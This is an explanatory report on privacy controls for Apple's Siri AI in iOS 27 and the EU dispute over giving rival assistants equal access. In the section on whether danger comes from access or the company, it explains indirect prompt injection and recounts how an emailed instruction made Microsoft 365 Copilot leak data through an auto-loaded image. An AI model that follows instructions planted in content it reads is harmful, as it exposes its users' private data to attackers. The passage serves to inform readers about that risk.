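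According to Apple, the log also includes requests from an Apple Watch and requests sent to extensions such as ChatGPT. Recent requests may be missing if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily off. Users can see in the log that a request went to PCC only after it has been sent, so the log is no substitute for the on-device-only mode that EFF suggested.

The Apple Intelligence data protection report may not always work. Before Siri AI, heise online's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* found that the report stayed empty for many users, for unclear reasons. An empty report could mean that the phone handled everything itself or that the log missed something, and the user would have no easy way to tell which.

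As Apple describes it, the log also leaves out requests to the ordinary Siri servers, because it records only requests to PCC and extensions. AppleStorm reports that Magid's dictated messages went to those ordinary servers, so a user could have exported a complete and accurate report in 2025 without finding any such messages in it.

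## Whether users can control what Siri AI reads

Since Apple released iOS 27.2 in late October, users have been able to block Siri AI from any app with a single setting. For the six weeks before that, they had to find several switches for each app, and none stopped Siri AI from reading the app's screen. Siri AI can still use every app the user has not excluded, and no setting confines it to the phone.

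### The switches at launch

In the first five weeks, EFF, Engadget and BGR all published guides to limiting Siri AI, but users could change different settings depending on which guide they followed.

In EFF's September 18 guide, Klosowski promised readers "some control" over what the new Siri could use. The privacy site anoni.net drew on that guide when it advised people to turn off Show Content in Search for each app they wanted to protect, according to its later article *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*. In Engadget's October 5 guide, *Siri can index more of your personal data*, Bonifacic (2026) also treated the problem as one of indexing. But on October 18, Adorno told BGR's readers to turn off Learn from this App.

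The table shows what these switches did, along with others that people might have tried.

| Setting | Effect of turning it off | What Siri AI could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Show Content in Search | Kept the app's content out of the phone's search, which Siri AI uses | Read the app's screen |
| Learn from this App | Stopped Siri from learning from the person's use of the app | Read the app's screen and probably search its content |
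| Suggest App | Stopped the phone from suggesting the app inside other apps | Read the app's screen and search its content |
| Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence | Stopped Apple from collecting the person's conversations with Siri for review | Everything it could do before |
| Siri AI | Brought back Siri Classic | Nothing |

Klosowski later called the launch controls "pretty confusing", and the guides support that description. Adorno, for example, ended a list of settings with advice to turn off a feature that identifies objects in screenshots, but the directions led to Turn Off Siri, which Apple says turns off the whole assistant.

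### Reading an app and learning from it

Apple's wording suggests that Show Content in Search mattered more than Learn from this App, which is much older than Siri AI. According to heise's *Siri learns from apps*, the text that iPhones showed beside the Learn from this App switch for a German banking app said Siri would learn from the person's use of the app and provide suggestions in other apps. In the privacy terms that Intego quoted in January 2025, Apple said the switch would stop apps from "contributing information to personalize Siri".

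Neither description includes a promise that Siri won't read the app's content. Siri could learn that someone opens a banking app every Friday without ever seeing the balance. Siri AI finds the content of messages and emails through the Spotlight index, so a switch that hides an app's content from search is a more direct way to keep that content from Siri AI. Magid's 2025 tests are another reason not to rely on Learn from this App, because the older Siri still sent dictated WhatsApp messages to Apple after he turned the setting off.

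Apple's phrase "contributing information" is vague and could cover content that an app adds to the index as well as records of how someone uses the app. heise complained that Apple had documented the switch inadequately and that people on social networks had come up with wild interpretations as a result. A cautious user would have turned off both switches at launch.

Turning off Show Content in Search may not have blocked all of Siri AI's access to an app's data either. TWiT, a technology podcast network, explained that a phone search looks in the local index without querying each app. Siri AI can also send a question to an app, if the developer has set this up, and the app then searches its own data. Hiding the app's indexed content would not necessarily prevent this.

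Turning off switches one app at a time was also tedious. Learn from this App had no master switch, as a user complained in *Do I have to turn off "Learn from this App"*, a thread on Apple's support forum. The user warned others that they would have to turn it off for every new app too. Apple had also moved the menu. heise found it under Siri & Search on older phones and under Apple Intelligence & Siri on newer ones, while Adorno's directions for iOS 27 went through a page called App Access.

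### Why the screen stayed open

*Signal blocks Siri AI and Gemini from reading your chats* explains that on-screen awareness captures the display. The feature doesn't need the search index, so a user who hides every Signal message from search could still expose an open conversation by calling up Siri.

At launch, Apple offered no switch to stop Siri AI from reading the screen of a particular app. The September article on anoni.net said that neither users nor app developers could block it. Signal later showed that developers could do so indirectly, by blocking all screenshots. In September, users could protect an app's screen only by closing the app before calling up Siri or by turning off Siri AI altogether.

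Returning to Siri Classic solved the problem in every app, but it also removed the protections of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) and the features that had made people want Siri AI. After iOS 27.2, EFF noted that people could still go back to Siri Classic "for now".

### Refusing to help train Apple's models

Users can limit what Apple keeps by declining to join the improvement programme and turning off Help Apple Improve Search, but Siri AI can still search their messages to answer their questions. These training settings are easy to mistake for access settings. Apple says it may send a small random sample of search queries to search tools to check the quality of its results.

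Refusing both does not keep all of a person's data out of training. Apple says it may fine-tune Siri and its speech recognition on the basic request data it keeps from everyone, and it mentions no separate switch to prevent this. This data reveals far less than the text of a conversation, but someone who refused both might reasonably assume that none of their data was used for training.

### How Excluded Apps works

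The setting added in iOS 27.2 is in Settings > Siri > Excluded Apps. Kasiya explains that the user taps Add Apps, selects the apps to block and taps the checkmark. To restore access, the user taps Edit on the same page and deletes the app from the list. Excluding an app does not remove it from the phone or affect its contents.

Excluding an app disables most of what Siri AI can do with it. Users who exclude Messages can no longer ask Siri to read their messages aloud or reply to them. Those who exclude Mail or WhatsApp may be unable to draft an email or send a text by voice. EFF also found that on-screen awareness stops working in that app, so a user who has excluded Signal cannot ask Siri to find an address in an open Signal chat.

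Apple's October privacy terms confirm part of this. According to the terms, the setting stops Siri from personalizing the user's experience with information the app contributes, taking actions in the app, or using its data for suggestions in other apps. This list includes what the Learn from this App switch used to control, and the terms no longer mention that switch for ordinary apps. They don't mention on-screen awareness either, so the evidence that the setting covers the screen comes from EFF.

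The setting also affects the phone's own search. Apple says in its release notes that the setting governs which apps "Siri, Search and suggestions can access". A person who excludes their email app should therefore expect its messages to disappear from the results when they search from the home screen, though they can presumably still search within the app itself.

Excluded Apps blocks an app from both ordinary search and Siri AI, which will annoy people who want only the search. Typed searches used the Spotlight index for years before Siri AI, and many people would not object to finding an old email that way. Apple has at least been consistent, because turning on Siri AI merges Siri with Spotlight, and a block that covered only one would be hard to explain. But separate switches would give users more choice.

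Apps built for earlier versions of Siri still have a switch called Use with Siri, under Settings > Siri > Suggestions. In its terms, Apple lists this switch separately and does not explain how it works with Excluded Apps, so someone with such an app should check both. App clips, small parts of an app that people can use without installing it, have their own switch.

### Why EFF called it a victory

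EFF had asked for a way to keep the phone's AI out of an app, and for the setting to be "straightforward and easy to understand". Klosowski thought the earlier controls did not meet that standard. Excluded Apps meets both requests. It gives users one list instead of several menus to search, and it also covers what is on the screen, which no switch for a single app had done.

EFF took the loss of features as a sign that the setting works. This is reasonable, since there would be cause to doubt the setting if Siri AI could still summarize a blocked app. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* also infers that if Siri AI cannot access an app's content, the phone will not send that content to a server with a request. That follows if the phone applies the block before it selects material for the model, which seems the most likely design.

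When Siri AI doesn't read from Signal, the user still can't tell whether the phone has deleted Signal's entries from the index. A technical test would be stronger evidence. Whether the entries remain hardly matters for most people, because the index stays on the phone, but it would matter to someone worried about a thief or a forensic tool getting into the device.

The setting that excludes apps from Siri is not hard to find, but people have to know that it exists. Engadget published a guide to it, *The underrated iOS setting that lets you exclude apps from Siri* (Evans, 2026), on December 1, five weeks after the update, which suggests that many readers still did not know about it. Evans recommended the setting for sensitive work emails and plans for a surprise party. The party plans probably have to be hidden from a relative in the same house, which server security cannot do.

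Excluded Apps gives only limited protection against someone who has the unlocked phone. Kasiya's steps for taking an app off the list don't include a passcode or face scan, so a prying partner could apparently restore Siri's access in a few taps. The list would also show the partner which apps the owner considered sensitive.

### Signal and work email, before and after

Ruth is a solicitor who likes using Siri AI for family messages, photos and travel plans. She does not want it to read her Signal conversations with clients or her work email, which she keeps in a separate app supplied by her firm.

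In September she would have turned off Show Content in Search and Learn from this App in the settings for both Signal and the firm's email app. Siri AI could then answer a question about her family's hotel without searching the firm's email, unless the email app also responded to Siri's queries directly. But if she called up Siri while a client's message was open, to ask about the message or perhaps just to set a timer, Siri AI could read the screen. To prevent this without giving up Siri AI, she would have had to leave Signal each time before using Siri.

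In iOS 27.2, a user can add her firm's email app and Signal to Excluded Apps. Siri AI can then no longer read a client's message on screen in either app, and it can still find a hotel booking in her personal email. But she then has to open the firm's app to find an old work email and type her Signal messages herself.

If Ruth reads both email accounts in Apple's Mail app, she can't exclude only the work account, because Excluded Apps lists apps, not accounts. Excluding Mail would also hide her family's hotel booking, so she would have to remove the work account from Mail and read it only in the firm's app. Siri AI could still read a meeting titled with a client's name in the Calendar app, even if the invitation came by work email. It could also read any document she had saved to Files or copied into Notes.

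If Siri AI summarized a work email before a user excluded the email app, the summary may still be in the Siri app. Since iOS 27.2, Siri AI can recall past conversations, so it might repeat the information without reading the excluded app again. Apple doesn't say that excluding an app removes old answers based on it, so the user should also check her saved conversations with Siri.

Notifications could also expose messages from an app that a user has excluded from Siri AI. For example, if a user has excluded Signal but a Signal message appears in a banner over their photos while they are using Siri AI, the text is on the screen of an app they have not excluded. It is unclear whether Siri AI would ignore the banner. Users can avoid this risk by setting Signal's notifications to hide the text.

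Ruth then has to check her other devices, and may have to repeat the steps there. Apple says that Siri settings sync through iCloud, but does not specify whether the list of excluded apps does too. The Mac matters most, because Excluded Apps is her only protection for Signal there, as *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) points out.

On her iPhone, Signal's screenshot block is a second barrier. It also covers the App Switcher, the view that shows small pictures of open apps. If she finds the block inconvenient, she could turn off Block Siri AI and take screenshots again. Excluded Apps should still keep Siri AI from reading the chat, but she would be relying on Apple's setting alone. None of these steps limits what Siri AI can read on a client's phone.

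### No way to keep everything on the phone

Excluded Apps only lets users allow or block Siri AI for a whole app. A user might be happy for Siri AI to search their Signal chats if the chats never left their phone, but Apple does not offer the on-device-only mode that EFF wants.

In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone asked whether organizations could allow Apple's AI features only if they ran on the device and sent nothing to PCC or ChatGPT. During testing of iOS 27, an Apple product manager replied that Apple does not provide a way to do this. Organizations could restrict particular apps or turn off individual features that might use a server. The product manager also promised more controls for Siri AI in later test versions, but EFF was still asking for an on-device-only option after iOS 27.2.

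Apple says in its privacy terms that any request to Siri AI may go to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), its server system. Readers of BGR's October guide might not see why they would need to control what Siri AI reads, because Adorno wrote there that requests involving personal context run on the device, so the content of messages "never leaves the iPhone". But Adorno also wrote that the phone sends a server the precise data it needs for a harder task. For a request that combines several messages, that data would presumably include some of their text.

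Apple already lets organizations require some simpler features to run only on the device. Its device management guide lists one such setting for dictation and another for translation, each of which prevents the device from sending that material to Siri's servers. Employers have no equivalent setting to keep Siri AI's processing on the phone.

Siri AI is harder to restrict to the phone than dictation is, because it sometimes relies on PCC to plan its answer. Without PCC, the phone's smaller models would have to plan every request, and they would fail at some of them. Apple might worry that people would turn on the restriction, forget about it and conclude that Siri AI was bad.

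For that reason, Apple should explain the restriction clearly, but it should still offer it. Adorno reports that personal context and app actions work without an internet connection. If so, the phone can already do part of the work on its own. A user could presumably turn on airplane mode before asking about a private message, though few people would do this often. A proper setting could let Siri AI answer what it can on the phone and tell the user when a request needs a server.

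A warning before each upload would address part of EFF's complaint. EFF's Klosowski is concerned that content from users' secure messaging apps may leave a device "without their knowledge". A warning would let users decide about each request, but if it appeared too often, they would soon get into the habit of tapping through it.

### Whether access should be on by default

Siri AI has access to the apps on the phone by default, and users can remove that access with the Excluded Apps setting. EFF would prefer that Siri AI have no access to encrypted conversations unless the user grants it.

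Apple has a good case for making the assistant useful from the start. People often ask for help because they do not remember where something is. The address of a restaurant that a friend recommended could be in a text, an email or a photo of a menu, and someone who had to choose the right app in advance would hardly need Siri AI. The watch party demonstration that Scientific American described would have failed without access to the user's Messages history.

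Siri AI would also make a poor first impression if it began with no access. Users would have to approve each app before Siri AI could search it, and people who face many permission requests tend to accept them without reading. The phone could still build its index for ordinary search, so users would not have a long wait after each approval. But many would probably grant access to a few apps, find that Siri AI missed things and give up on it.

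Apple can also point out that users have to turn Siri AI on. But that one choice covers later changes too, such as the sources Apple added in iOS 27.2 and any apps the user installs later. Siri AI can read what a new app's developer makes available to it and what the app shows on screen, until the user remembers to exclude the app.

Google's Gemini takes a different approach on Android phones but doesn't solve the problem either. EFF liked that people must opt in before Gemini can use a connected app, though it found the process less intuitive than Apple's. But users cannot turn off Gemini's ability to read notifications or the screen for individual apps. Turning off the setting that lets Gemini read notifications also disables basic functions such as timers, so EFF thought most people already had it on. Requiring users to opt in does little to protect a Signal user's messages if Gemini can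 read them in notifications.

EFF's principle would require Siri AI to ask permission only before searching end-to-end encrypted messages. Photos, notes and ordinary email could stay available by default, which would preserve much of what Apple advertises. However, the requirement would cover Apple's own Messages app, because iMessage is end-to-end encrypted, and many of Apple's best examples begin with something a friend sent in a message.

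A single question during setup would be a reasonable compromise. When someone turned on Siri AI, the phone could list their messaging apps, let them choose which ones Siri AI may read, and explain that some requests go to a server. Most people would probably allow Messages, and answering would take only a few seconds. Ruth would leave Signal unticked during setup, instead of learning from a news site weeks later that she could exclude it.

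## Whether rival assistants should get the same access

Apple argues that it would be dangerous to give other companies' assistants the access Siri AI has to people's messages and files. European Union competition law would require this on iPhones and iPads, so Apple has not released Siri AI on those devices in the EU. The European Commission, which enforces the law, replies that Apple is free to release Siri AI if it gives rivals an equal chance.

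### What the law requires

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets extra rules for "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. The Commission has designated Apple as a gatekeeper for iOS and iPadOS, among other products. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that Apple could still plan Siri AI for European Macs and the Vision Pro because the designation does not cover their operating systems.

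Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the same operating system features that its own services use. If Siri AI can search messages, read the screen and act in apps on a European iPhone, ChatGPT or Claude must be able to do the same for users who consent.

*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026), a working paper for the think tank Bruegel, makes the economic case for this rule. Most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on that phone has no other way to reach them. To compete, an assistant needs to be quick to call up, and it needs information from the user's apps, the ability to act in them and enough processing power. A phone maker that holds back any of these from rivals can make its own assistant look better without improving it. Scott Morton wants regulators to act early because they spent more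 than a decade trying to curb Google's power in web search, largely without success.

Under the DMA's safety exception, a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, if it can justify them. A company that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, so releasing Siri AI first and arguing about the exception later could have been very expensive for Apple.

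### Apple's reasons

According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the law would force the company to open people's private data to any virtual assistant as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. Apple said those assistants could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and control other apps, and users might not be able to follow what they were doing. It added that security researchers had already shown how attackers could hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

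Apple said it had designed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent that would let other assistants use Siri AI's features safely. Apple's statement does not explain how it would work. If it resembled Siri AI's own orchestrator, a rival assistant looking for the Lisbon hotel's confirmation number might send a query and get back one email, without being able to browse the rest of the mailbox. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. It says the Commission rejected this plan and every other proposal Apple made.

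An intermediary of this kind is a good idea in principle, since most questions need only a little of the data on a phone. Apple promised rivals the same capabilities as Siri AI, while Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reported that the proposal would protect privacy by limiting the data assistants could access. But if Apple filtered the data more strictly for rivals than for Siri AI, the safeguard would also give Siri AI an advantage.

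Well before this dispute, Apple (2025) recommended repealing the DMA in a submission to the Commission's review of the law. The company also suggested that, if the law stayed, its enforcers should have to involve the EU's data protection and cybersecurity agencies. Although Apple opposed the law, its suggestion would be a sensible way to handle a dispute over assistants that read private messages.

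### The Commission's answer

The day after Apple's announcement, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only". *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reported his claim that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution. Regnier said the Commission could not grant the exemption, just as a police officer would not exempt a driver from the speed limit. According to PYMNTS, he also said Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met "essential EU privacy and security standards".

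The European Commission repeats most of this in its written *EU Citizens Q&A*. It says Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply with the law, and that an exemption might have entrenched Apple's position in a new market.

Apple says it offered a solution, but the Commission says Apple offered no legal one. Both could be right if Apple had a design for the intermediary but wanted to launch Siri AI before rivals could use the intermediary. Siri AI might then have been the only assistant on European iPhones with full access to people's apps for up to 18 months. Many users would have got used to it, and later rivals would have had to persuade them to switch.

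Apple and the EU kept talking. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a video call on June 30 between Apple's Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. Neither the call nor the release of iOS 27 in September ended the deadlock. Siri AI was still missing from iPhones and iPads in the EU on November 2, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*.

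### Whether the danger comes from the access or the company

Apple's warning about hijacked assistants applies to Siri AI too. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. Siri AI can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out, a combination that makes these attacks dangerous, according to Simon Willison, whom Scientific American cites.

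In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, that let an attacker steal data by sending the victim an email containing instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot followed those instructions, and the data leaked through an image that the software loaded automatically, without the victim clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it.

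This attack needed only the assistant's access to customers' data, not misuse of that data by anyone at Microsoft. Apple may defend Siri AI better than some rivals would defend their assistants, but no independent tests supported that when Apple made its argument in June. Apple does have a fair point about the number of assistants, however. Someone who gives three assistants access to their messages gives attackers three possible targets, and the weakest could expose everything.

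Other risks depend much more on the company. Once an email reaches an assistant's servers, its maker might delete it after answering, keep it for years or train a model on it. A rival might use ordinary servers, without the protections of Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC). EU data protection law applies to all these companies, but a company can still read the data on its own ordinary servers. The user's consent doesn't fully solve the problem either, because messages contain other people's information. If Sam lets a careless company's assistant search his texts, that company also gets Leah's diagnosis.

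Apple is therefore right to want conditions on who gets access, but this argument would justify shutting rivals out only if they could not meet those conditions.

### Gemini on Android

Google's Gemini already has deep access to Android phones, and users can limit some parts of that access much more precisely than others. The table is based on *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*, which summarizes EFF's findings.

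| What Gemini can use | Setting that controls it | Can users limit it app by app? |
|---|---|---|
| Content from connected apps | Connected Apps | Yes |
| Notifications | Device Assistance, within Connected Apps | No |
| What is on the screen | Use screen and app data, under Screen context | No |

Signal does not support app connections, so Gemini cannot read its stored chats. But if the user has turned on the relevant features, a message can still reach Gemini when it arrives as a notification or when the chat is open. Refusing to connect an app therefore protects old conversations better than new ones. Signal's November update addresses screen access but not notifications.

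EFF wants Google to let users turn off notification reading and screen context for individual apps. On iPhones, Excluded Apps already lets users do this for screen context. But Gemini's app connections are opt-in, unlike Siri AI's access. Neither company's controls are better in every respect, which weakens the idea that only Apple's assistant is safe.

### ChatGPT and Messages on the Mac

Mac users can already give another company's assistant access to their texts. On August 20, OpenAI announced a plug-in that lets ChatGPT read, summarize, draft and send messages in Apple's Messages app. It works in ChatGPT's desktop app and with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Users can approve each message or let ChatGPT send messages automatically. The Freedom of the Press Foundation found it unclear whether Apple was directly involved in developing the plug-in.

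Apps on a Mac normally need a permission called Full Disk Access to read the Messages history, so the plug-in presumably needs it too. That permission also covers Mail data, Safari data and backups, which is far more than the task requires. An intermediary like the one Apple proposed for European iPhones could be an improvement, because ChatGPT would not need permission to read the whole disk to find one text.

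OpenAI told TechCrunch that message content stays on the user's computer and that it does not save this content on its servers, though users can choose to store conversation data in the cloud. But ChatGPT's main models run on servers, so if someone asks for a summary of a group chat, the text presumably has to be sent there for processing, even if it isn't saved.

Apple makes a similar promise about PCC, but iPhones and outside researchers can check the software on those servers. OpenAI's statement, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation relays it, offers no comparable check. Even a user who trusts both companies equally would have better evidence for Apple's promise.

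Apple also allows a narrower kind of access on the iPhone, in which Siri can pass requests to ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) reported in March that Apple planned to extend this arrangement to competing services in iOS 27. Siri would still control what is passed on. That limits what another company receives, but it does not give a rival the equal footing that the DMA requires.

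### Whether rivals could have to meet Apple's standard

The best evidence that Europe would accept conditions on rivals is a decision about Google. On July 16, the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to other companies' assistants, including the central store of app data and the ability to operate apps. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google may restrict five of the most sensitive features to assistants that meet standards for privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent bodies will certify assistants, and Google must decide on each application within four weeks.

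This goes further than the Commission was previously willing to go with Apple. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, cites an earlier decision on connecting headphones, watches and other devices to iPhones, in which the Commission said a gatekeeper could not reject other companies merely because it did not trust them. The Commission also said the DMA's exception covered only the integrity of the system, and that lawmakers had rejected broader exceptions for cybersecurity and data protection. The analysis suggests that the Commission now sees AI assistants as riskier than headphones.

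It also warns that certification gives Google power over its competitors. Some criteria are vague, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened" against the risks of acting on a user's behalf. Google could also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it had consistent evidence of serious harm to users. A company could use these powers to protect people, but it could also use them dishonestly to slow down a rival. Apple would have the same temptation, which is a good reason to leave as much of the decision as possible to independent certifiers.

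Google objected to the decision anyway, warning that sharing data and opening Android could undermine users' privacy and security, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine*. Apple and Google have the same commercial reason to make this argument, though Apple's customers might find it less convincing from Google, an advertising company.

Apple can fairly point out that Google has until August 2027 to open most of the features, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Gemini can keep its head start in the meantime. The Commission could answer that Gemini was already on people's phones, whereas Apple asked to launch a new assistant with an advantage the law forbids. To a small competitor, though, a year's wait for Android would feel much like an 18-month wait for the iPhone.

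A similar decision for iOS could settle which safeguards Apple may impose. The European Commission (2026) said when it announced the Google measures that such decisions carry no fines and are not findings on whether a company has broken the law. Some of Apple's protections would be easy to extend to all assistants. One list of excluded apps could apply to every assistant on the phone, and an intermediary could give each one only the data it needs for a request.

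Requiring servers as secure as PCC would be harder. Other companies can rent hardware with similar protections, but the November breaches showed that this does not guarantee a safe service. Apple needed years of work and Google's data centres to build its own version. A small European company might be unable to afford anything comparable, so the requirement could protect users but leave them with only the largest companies to choose from. It might work better to require strong server protections only for the most sensitive material, such as encrypted chats, and to exempt assistants that process that material entirely on the phone. Apple would also have to explain why ChatGPT can receive requests through Siri today without meeting such a standard.

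The Google decision has a gap that any version for the iPhone should avoid. Its five restricted features do not include "ambient data", the live feed from a phone's microphone, camera and screen. An assistant without certification could therefore get that feed if the user consented, under the same conditions that apply to Google. For someone with an encrypted chat open, access to the live feed matters more than whether the assistant can search the app's stored data.

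Google must also avoid putting rivals' users through unnecessary extra steps. Scott Morton supports this approach because platforms have used repeated warnings and permission screens to discourage people from using competing services. If the Commission applied the same rule to Apple, the company would find it hard to make ChatGPT ask before reading each messaging app while giving Siri AI access to all of them by default. To impose stricter permissions on rivals, Apple would probably have to accept them for Siri AI too, which is close to what EFF has wanted for encrypted chats.
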